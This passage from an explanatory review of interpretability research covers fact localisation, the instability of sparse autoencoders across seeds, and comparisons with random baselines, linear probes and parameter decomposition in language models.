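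The experiment confirms that a method can change a model's output without changing the weights that hold the fact. It does not test causal tracing directly, because Boglioni and colleagues used layers chosen in earlier work instead of running causal tracing themselves. Randomly scattered weights are also an unusually difficult target, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary dense models may not store memories in one place.

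Where a fact is stored may not be the only thing that matters for removing it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that models whose representations overlap less lose less of their other knowledge when the data and removal methods are the same. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about storage as only one input in choosing which weights to change.

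### Whether a fact has a location

Poor tools explain why models collapse after some ROME edits, as well as much of the spillover, and researchers have already reduced both problems. Poor tools don't explain why tracing and editing can point to different layers. Tracing finds activations that can restore an answer, while editing finds weights that can be changed to override it. Both results can be correct, so this part of the disagreement comes from using "location" for two different things.

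Researchers have not yet determined which weights hold the original fact. It is probably spread across several layers and many neurons, since their contributions add up in the residual stream and no single neuron usually determines a layer's output. But nobody has shown whether different phrasings use separate copies of a fact or different parts of one distributed copy. A good test would reliably erase the fact for one phrasing, check all the other phrasings, and compare the damage with the effect of erasing the same number of random neurons.

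Where a model stores a fact depends on what counts as storing it. One reasonable criterion is the smallest set of weights whose removal makes the model lose the fact in every phrasing but changes nothing else. Several different sets might meet this criterion, as happened with circuits, and methods that split whole weight matrices into parts may suggest another criterion. The planted facts had a definite location because the training procedure gave them one, which ordinary training doesn't do.

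## Sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same model

If neither neurons nor layers are the right units for describing what a language model stores, researchers need another way to divide up its activations. A popular choice is the directions that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns in order to reconstruct the activations. Many researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a feature the model uses. One way to test this is to train another SAE that differs only in its random seed. If the hope is right, both SAEs should learn the same directions.

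### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants b and c, while σ is a fixed function that turns most entries of z into zeros. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and the corresponding column of D is that latent's direction. The columns form the dictionary, and z is the code of x. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore c plus a sum of a few dictionary directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. An SAE for a small model might use 4,096 directions to describe activations with 768 coordinates, with only 40 of those directions active at a time.

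Training minimises the squared distance between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂, ‖x − x̂‖². As with the three features stored in two coordinates, many different codes can rebuild the same x, so training must also favour sparse codes.

The standard method is an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

Here σ is ReLU, and a larger λ gives sparser codes. Training keeps every dictionary direction at length one, because otherwise shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The other common method, TopK, has no penalty and fixes the number of active latents by keeping the k largest entries of z and setting the rest to zero. The L1 penalty discourages large activations instead of fixing that number.

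### Two seeds, one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

The order of latents is as arbitrary as that of neurons, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder's directions and once on the rows of the encoder, which determine when each latent is active. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

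Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a neuron layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared only 30%.

The threshold isn't especially strict, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. It also isn't arbitrary, because the similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated pairs. The result barely changed when Paulo and Belrose matched each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, even if several latents shared a neighbour.

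The unmatched latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but many had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only that description, a language model was 86.5% accurate at telling which texts activated the latent, compared with 50% for guessing. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside words. A single SAE therefore misses features that another would have found. Training more SAEs reduces the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

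Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced it. The effect of dictionary size suggests that making an SAE bigger may not produce a complete list of the model's features.

SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence in general to the many local optima of the loss, and suggest that TopK may make it worse because it is discontinuous. For example, if only one latent can be active and two have values of 1.00 and 0.99, TopK keeps the first and sets the second to zero. If a tiny change in the weights reverses their order, the first drops to zero and the second jumps to about 1. With ReLU, both would stay active and hardly change. Since a latent learns mainly from the inputs on which it is active, small initial differences could grow into different dictionaries.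 This explanation is plausible, but Paulo and Belrose did not test it separately.

### Four exact codes for one vector

Better training could help with local optima. But even perfect training might not produce a unique result, because the same activation can have several exact codes. Consider a dictionary with four directions in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 1)/√2, d₄ = (1, −1)/√2

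The vector (2, 1) has four exact codes that use two directions each and no negative activations:

| Directions | Code for (2, 1) | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ and d₂ | 2d₁ + 1d₂ | 3 |
| d₁ and d₃ | 1d₁ + 1.41d₃ | 2.41 |
| d₃ and d₄ | 2.12d₃ + 0.71d₄ | 2.83 |
| d₂ and d₄ | 3d₂ + 2.83d₄ | 5.83 |

These all have two active latents and no error, so the training objective of a TopK SAE with k = 2 does not distinguish between them. The L1 penalty, however, is lowest for d₁ and d₃.

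The code with the lowest sparsity penalty may not be the one the model uses. Suppose that d₁ tracks whether a text is about money, d₂ tracks whether it is a question, and later layers use the two separately. The code that matches the model's computation is then 2d₁ + 1d₂. Removing d₂ leaves (2, 0), which removes only the information about questions. In the code with the lowest penalty, removing d₃ leaves (1, 0), so an ablation based on the SAE would also halve the signal for money, even though the model uses the two properties separately.

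An SAE also has to learn its dictionary. It might never learn d₃ if questions about money were rare, but if they were common, the L1 penalty would favor a separate direction for the combination. The example is also unusual because it has three directions in a plane, which are always linearly dependent. A space with hundreds of dimensions can hold many more linearly independent directions, so whether real codes are ambiguous depends on the dictionary.

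### When a dictionary determines its codes

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish variation in the dictionary from variation in the codes between training runs. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and almost the same codes, apart from the order and sign of the directions.

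Two training runs can learn the same dictionary but encode the same input differently. Nelson and colleagues prove that there is a dictionary for which any continuous encoder with at most k active latents can be replaced by another that reconstructs the data equally well. If the data use certain directions in this dictionary, the two encoders activate different latents on some inputs. The proof places all the dictionary's directions in a k-dimensional space, like the four directions in a plane with k = 2.

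The theorem establishes only that at least one such dictionary exists. If all the directions of an SAE with k = 40 lay in the same 40 of 768 dimensions, the SAE would probably reconstruct most activations badly, and researchers would notice. According to its abstract, the paper shows theoretically that SAEs are highly unstable, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

A classical condition called the restricted isometry property rules out these cases. It requires decoding to roughly preserve length, so that for some δ below 1,

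(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

To guarantee unique codes, this must hold for every z with up to 2k nonzero entries. If two codes z and z′, each with k active latents, decode to the same vector, then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, the left-hand inequality applies, and z − z′ must have length zero, so the codes are identical. The dictionary in the plane fails this condition because subtracting the code for d₃ and d₄ from the code for d₁ and d₂ gives (2, 1, −2.12, −0.71), which is far from zero but decodes to zero.

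With 4,096 directions, there are far too many combinations to check. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the property only for combinations of latents that occur when the SAE encodes two real activations. They can estimate this relaxed condition from samples and add a term to the training loss that penalizes violations.

They also prove that the relaxed condition is enough for near-identifiability if both SAEs reconstruct the data accurately and the data are varied enough. For example, each direction must sometimes be the only one that two activations have in common. The differences between the SAEs then shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, they found that one of their assumptions about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

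Current SAEs are far too inaccurate for this guarantee to apply. With k = 40 and activations of length one, the theorem requires every reconstruction error to be shorter than 0.007, even in the best case. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model had a root-mean-square error of 0.38.

### Changing the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK SAE. The first is AbsTopK, taken from earlier work, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. Ordinary TopK dictionaries often contain a direction and its near-opposite, and AbsTopK lets one latent represent both. The second change is a penalty for violating the relaxed condition. The resulting model is called iSAE.

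In the plane, the correct activation for d₁ is the first coordinate if its partner is d₂, but the first coordinate minus the second if its partner is d₃. A single row of encoder weights can't compute both. The third change addresses this with a multistep encoder, which feeds its first code back into itself and revises it, for five steps in total.

The researchers trained each version several times on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and k = 40. They measured the average cosine similarity of matched directions and the overlap of the codes, which is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

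| SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE with multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents correspond, and 0.631 means about 31. AbsTopK accounts for all of this gain, and adding the penalty reversed part of it. The multistep encoder produced the best reconstructions but a slightly lower overlap than ordinary TopK, although its activation values differed less between runs. On a vision model, however, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585.

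The full design reached an overlap of 0.997 on synthetic data made from 4,096 random directions, compared with 0.113 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that stability is still far from perfect on real activations, and they suspect that training is the main obstacle. Another possibility is that real activations aren't sparse sums of fixed directions.

### How much consistency training can achieve

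After Paulo and Belrose released the first version of their study in January 2025, other researchers replied that low consistency isn't inevitable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) trained seven kinds of SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, with three seeds each. They chose the settings that gave each kind its highest consistency, and TopK SAEs reached a consistency of about 0.80.

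The figure of 0.80 is the average cosine similarity of all matched pairs, not the share of latents that the SAEs had in common. If 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.99 and the other 30% had 0.35, the average would also be 0.80. But the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference from the earlier 42%. In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues analysed, about 83% of pairs had a similarity above 0.58. That threshold is looser than the one used for the 42%, but the share is much larger. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size and chose their settings for consistency between runs.

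They also found TopK more consistent than the standard L1 method, the opposite of Paulo and Belrose's result. This is probably because their L1 SAEs had many rarely active latents, which matched poorly. Together, the two studies suggest that training details matter at least as much as the choice between TopK and L1.

Agreement between SAEs also depends on the size of the dictionary. In a synthetic test with 16 true directions and 16 latents, Song and colleagues found that TopK recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for L1. When they used 160 latents for 80 true directions, each SAE still recovered the directions well (0.95), but the SAEs agreed less with each other (0.77), because several latents could represent the same direction. With 80 latents for 800 true directions, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Nobody knows how many features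 a language model has, or whether that number is well defined, so researchers can't choose a dictionary size to match it.

An average also hides large differences between latents. In Pythia, matched pairs had a similarity of 0.96 among the most frequently active latents but only 0.51 among the rarest. This is a concern for safety research because the features that matter most, such as ones related to deception, may rarely be active.

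SAEs share more latents when they are trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch instead of for each token, the share of matched latents rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. For ReLU, it rose from 28% to 47%.

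Reconstruction quality had often neared its final level much earlier, so a good reconstruction score is little evidence that the latents are reproducible. The matching figures may also understate how much the latents depend on the seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights.

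Undertraining might also explain the lowest published figures. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents matched across seeds. It counted a pair as matched only if each latent was the other's nearest neighbour, but Paulo and Belrose found that the choice of matching rule made little difference.

But more data can't remove every disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents under certain conditions. Two of these conditions don't depend on the amount of data: training must find the best solution, and that solution must be unique.

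### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which latents fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of those SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

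About 52% of the latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and the other 38% fell in between. The unstable ones mostly responded to spelling, for example to words beginning with "Tro", while the stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings.

Removing some of the stable latents from the reconstruction also did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions, than removing unstable ones. The researchers tested the two groups in separate runs and removed four times as many unstable latents, because those were active less often. This result makes seed dependence less worrying for someone who wants a broad description of the layer. But the test measures average damage over ordinary text, so a latent that matters only in rare situations would barely affect the result.

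Individual unstable latents didn't reappear across seeds, but the main dimensions of the unstable directions from one seed also captured most of the unstable directions from other seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs learn the same subspace but different directions within it.

A synthetic test showed that this can happen. It used 100 true directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds consistently found the other 80 directions. They also found the plane, but latents for the 20 directions in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is the same kind of crowding as in the example with four codes.

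In GPT-2, the shared subspace is much larger than a plane. The unstable directions effectively occupied 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A subspace of about 450 dimensions contains so many possible directions that finding the same subspace again does little to identify the features in it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

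Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off near 8% at ten billion tokens. Changing the type of SAE had a larger effect. The table includes JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. Explained variance is the fraction of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| SAE | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
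|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 penalty nearly eliminated unstable latents but made reconstruction noticeably worse. To avoid this trade-off, Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many seeds, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. The new SAE had few unstable latents and reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE. However, some of its latents became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction.

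### Agreement between seeds and agreement with the model

An L1 penalty removes most of the seed dependence in GPT-2, so seed dependence is not an irreducible ambiguity of SAEs in general. But the penalty does this by favoring codes with low total activation, which the language model's own training did not reward. In the example with four codes, every seed could produce d₁ and d₃ even though the model uses d₁ and d₂, and retraining the SAE would never reveal the mistake.

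For latents that share a subspace, the answer depends on how later layers use it. If they respond to the position within the subspace as a whole, the subspace is the real unit, and different choices of direction within it are only relabellings, like rotations of the residual stream. If they use particular directions, some dictionaries are right and others are wrong. Reconstruction and sparsity alone may not show which are right, but interventions might. Removing a direction that later layers use separately should change one aspect of the model's behaviour, while removing a mixture of these directions should change several.

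The codes also vary between training runs. Even in the most consistent SAE in the Pythia-160M comparison, about nine of the 40 active latents changed when the researchers retrained it. An explanation of an answer in terms of its active latents could therefore change with the seed, even if the dictionary hardly did.

Stability reflects something about the trained model, because it drops sharply when researchers train SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. But it doesn't show that the model uses a feature, since two SAEs trained on the same activations can both find a pattern that later layers don't use, just as a probe can. Ruling this out requires a comparison with random directions or with a model whose features researchers already know.

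## Sparse autoencoders compared with random directions and known features

Agreement between SAEs doesn't show that they have found the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports two comparisons that don't depend on such agreement. The researchers trained SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew, and they compared SAEs trained on real activations with versions that had some weights fixed at random values.

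### Recovering known features

The artificial activations had 100 coordinates. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions to serve as the true features and built each activation as a sum:

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it isn't, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. All features were equally common in the simpler of two settings. In the more realistic one, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

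The researchers tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs arrange their latents in nested groups. Each SAE tested had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data.

In the realistic setting, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. In the simpler setting, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and the other three recovered almost none, although those three still explained about two-thirds of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the dictionary.

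In the realistic setting, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct the data well without the rare features, which add little to the average error. Rarity can't explain the results in the simpler setting, where every feature matters equally. The three designs must have learned other directions there that reconstruct the data fairly well. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many different combinations of 20 come close to any given vector.

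### Whether the failure is inherent

In the simpler setting, TopK recovered nearly every feature, which shows that the data contained enough information to identify those features and that an SAE could use it. The other designs' failure there was therefore not due to an ambiguity that no SAE could resolve.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because a fixed number of active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The true number of active features varied, typically between about 15 and 25, so TopK's fixed count of 20 was slightly wrong for most activations. BatchTopK can vary the number of latents between activations, yet it did far worse.

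TopK's results also depend on the choice of k. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes another synthetic experiment, with 128 true features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. A larger k helped on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic test with correlated features, where Korznikov and colleagues found that raising k from 20 to 100 increased the average similarity between true features and learned directions from 0.64 to 0.83. TopK was again the best of the four designs. Nobody knows the right k for a real language model, and good reconstruction doesn't show that researchers have found it.

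Even TopK missed 57% of the features in the realistic setting. If these were the rarest features, they accounted for only about 1% of all activity. More than a tenth of the features appeared in fewer than one activation in 100,000. More data might recover some of the missed features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe training methods that improve the recovery of rare concepts by sampling specialised text or giving rare cases more weight.

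### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Because no list of true features exists for real activations, researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations, how easily its latents can be described, and how useful they are for classifying text or editing the model's answers. High scores on these measures would show that an SAE had learned the model's features only if an SAE with random parts scored much worse.

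Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, along with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary directions are random and never change. The SAE still learns when each latent should be active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder trains normally.
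- **Frozen encoder.** The directions that determine when latents are active are random and never change. The SAE still learns the activation thresholds and the dictionary.

The headline results for Gemma are close. The best baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. For sparse probing the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and for causal editing 0.73 and 0.72. But no single baseline achieved all of these. The following results are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12, with an average of 160 active latents:

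| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Among the baselines, the frozen decoder did best at probing but was poor at editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at editing but not at probing. Across all models, layers and baselines, the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on editing and single-latent probing, and in all 30 on explained variance.

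### What the baselines still learn

The baselines are also not completely random. The frozen-decoder experiments above used random directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so the directions already reflected where the activations vary most.

The soft-frozen decoder has considerable freedom. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. Suppose a latent starts at d₀, at right angles to a feature f. It can then learn

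d = 0.8d₀ + 0.6f

which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong match. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a randomly placed feature has almost no chance of lying within the range allowed to any latent. This rules out close alignment but not a partial match of this kind. They also tested a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible match to about 0.31. Editing then fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and single-latent probing from 0.659 to 0.637, both modest declines.

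The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline for interpretability, because the encoder determines when a latent is active and the test is about predicting that. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 texts that activated it strongly, then used only that description to find the 50 activating texts in a set of 100. A high score with a frozen decoder isn't surprising, because the encoder can still learn meaningful activation patterns. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, which is notable for random directions but far from the trained SAE's average score of 0.90.

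### Weak measurements

In single-latent probing, researchers start by finding the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment. Among the 73,728 latents in each Gemma SAE, some will separate the two groups by chance. As with control tasks for probes, researchers can therefore learn little from a high score until they know how well a random alternative would do.

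In the editing test, researchers try to change one fact about a subject while preserving others. For example, they copy some latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. They train a mask to choose which latents to copy. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5.

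The results for Llama confirm this. One frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but still scored 0.485 for editing, while the fully trained SAE of the same design scored only 0.527. On Gemma, the frozen decoder's 0.554 is also barely better than doing nothing. The soft-frozen decoder did succeed, scoring 0.728, which shows that editing can work well without directions that closely match the model's features.

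An earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, but the current version criticises the metrics and says the results are not a verdict against SAEs. The current conclusion is better, because similar scores for trained and partly random SAEs can't show whether the trained SAE found the right features. The same problem applies to the paper's claim that TopK's advantage on synthetic data disappears on real activations. The evidence for this is that partly random TopK SAEs also score well, which doesn't show how many real features the trained one recovered.

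In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights had latents about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. A good interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a latent reflects something the model learned.

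Consistency between seeds may be a more discriminating test, since it fell sharply in a randomised GPT-2. SAEs with soft-frozen decoders would probably fail it too. If two such SAEs start from different random directions and each moves one direction as far as allowed towards the same feature, the two resulting directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.36. Paulo and Belrose required a similarity of 0.7 to count a latent as shared, so the latents their SAEs shared must have moved well beyond the soft-frozen limit.

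### One description for several latents

A description can predict a latent's activations accurately without identifying that latent, because it may fit others equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand, using only 235 different labels. Although more than half the labels applied to just one latent each, 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

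These numbers somewhat overstate the problem. McCann pooled two models and many layers, and latents in different layers can reasonably share a label if they carry the same information. Many of the labelled latents also concern the same narrow area of grammar. But pooling layers doesn't explain every shared label, since all ten latents labelled "she" came from the same part of the same layer.

More detailed descriptions could remove some of this ambiguity. The experts' notes distinguish some of the "plural nouns" latents by context, such as algebra or scientific writing. The usual interpretability test gives little incentive to include such details. It compares texts that activate a latent with random texts that don't, so "plural nouns" could score well for all 101 latents. McCann proposes a harder test, in which a judge uses the description to distinguish texts that activate one latent from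 texts that activate a similar one. A description that fits both equally well would score about 0.5. McCann has not yet applied this test, or measured how often machine-written descriptions overlap.

### SAE latents against ordinary probes

SAEs can also be evaluated by whether they help with a practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these SAE probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

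Their main test measured whether adding SAE probes helps a researcher who already has the five classifiers. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them also didn't improve average performance when examples were scarce or one class was rare. For mislabelled training data, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

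SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the English phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The latent mostly tracked the English words, although its description had suggested a general concept.

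The choice of baseline strongly affected how good SAEs appeared. SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when both they and the baselines used only the last token, on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use every token, and on 8.7% when both could. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

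Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that hadn't appeared in training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data, while about 20 latents could but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

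Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than those trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore discarded some relevant information, so the problem wasn't only that the probes used too few latents. Partly because of these results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

Both groups did find SAEs useful for exploring data. Smith and colleagues used latents to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that revealed many errors in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, though they later found that logistic regression could reveal them too.

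### Steering with better labels

Researchers can also steer a model by setting a latent to a high value as the model generates text, for example to make it mention baseball. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for this task, found that SAEs did worse than simple baselines and that prompting the model worked much better.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that much of the problem lay in how researchers had labelled and selected the latents. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. They also chose a steering strength for each latent, whereas *AxBench* had used one for all of them. With these changes, SAEs still did worse than prompting, but for several sites they performed about as well as the benchmark's LoRA baseline, which trains a small set of additional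 weights.

This is a partial rebuttal, because the method uses labelled data to choose the latents. A fair comparison would give the same data to a simpler method that steers along a direction in the raw activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues report such a comparison for controlling which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes in. Steering along the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same approach applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods' best settings used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

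### Whether usefulness tests the right thing

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the probing results don't show whether SAEs represent concepts clearly. In Marks's view, the experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it uses only a few understandable concepts, and it might not do so even with a perfect SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage.

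Marks prefers tests that use people's understanding of the latents. For example, if a classifier has learned to predict people's professions partly from their gender, researchers can remove the latents related to gender even without labelled data that separates gender from profession. Marks acknowledges, however, that deleting gendered words also works well on the best-known version of this task.

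One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap between SAEs and linear probes would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concept. But another commenter pointed out that a model might use its own notion of harm, slightly different from the dataset's. A linear probe trained on the dataset's labels would learn the human notion, while an SAE might correctly find the model's. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. Smith and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because they labelled requests as harmful whether or not the model refused them.

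## Splitting the weights of a small language model into parts

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations, but its latents don't correspond to any particular weights. Parameter decomposition divides the weights into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the idea on toy models with known mechanisms, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more reliable and reduced the compute it needs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and their collaborators applied a version called adversarial parameter decomposition to every layer of a small language model (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026).

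An SAE is a separate network with its own architecture, so it can rebuild activations in ways that the model never uses. Splitting the weights into parts makes this less likely, because any selection of the parts is a possible set of weights for the original architecture. Researchers can therefore run the model with some parts removed and observe what it does.

### From a matrix to a list of parts

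Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W as a sum of parts and a small remainder Δ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part has rank one, like the change ROME makes to a matrix. A part outputs its write direction u, scaled by how far the input lies along its read direction v. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

A second network estimates which parts each input needs. For every part at every token position, it produces a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the part must stay intact, while 0 means that removing any fraction of it should leave the model's output unchanged. To test these estimates, the researchers multiply each part by

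m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 whatever r is. If g is 0, m can take any value from 0 to 1. Some values of r are random. Others come from an optimiser, the adversary, that searches for the most damaging combination. Training adjusts the parts and the importances together to meet four requirements:

1. The parts and the remainder sum to the original weights.
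2. Each input needs as few parts as possible.
3. Any set of parts that includes the needed ones produces the original output.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

Requiring every such set to work is a much stricter test than requiring the needed parts to work alone. Suppose that one part adds 3 to the score of "her" and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once could classify both as unneeded. Removing only one shifts the score by 3, and the adversary can find this combination, so both parts count as needed.

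The stricter requirement also rules out a lookup table. For each training text, we could invent a part that alone reproduces the model's output on that text, then add one last part to make the sum correct. Each text would need only one part, but the parts would explain nothing about how the model works. This decomposition fails the requirement because switching on the parts for other texts ruins the output.

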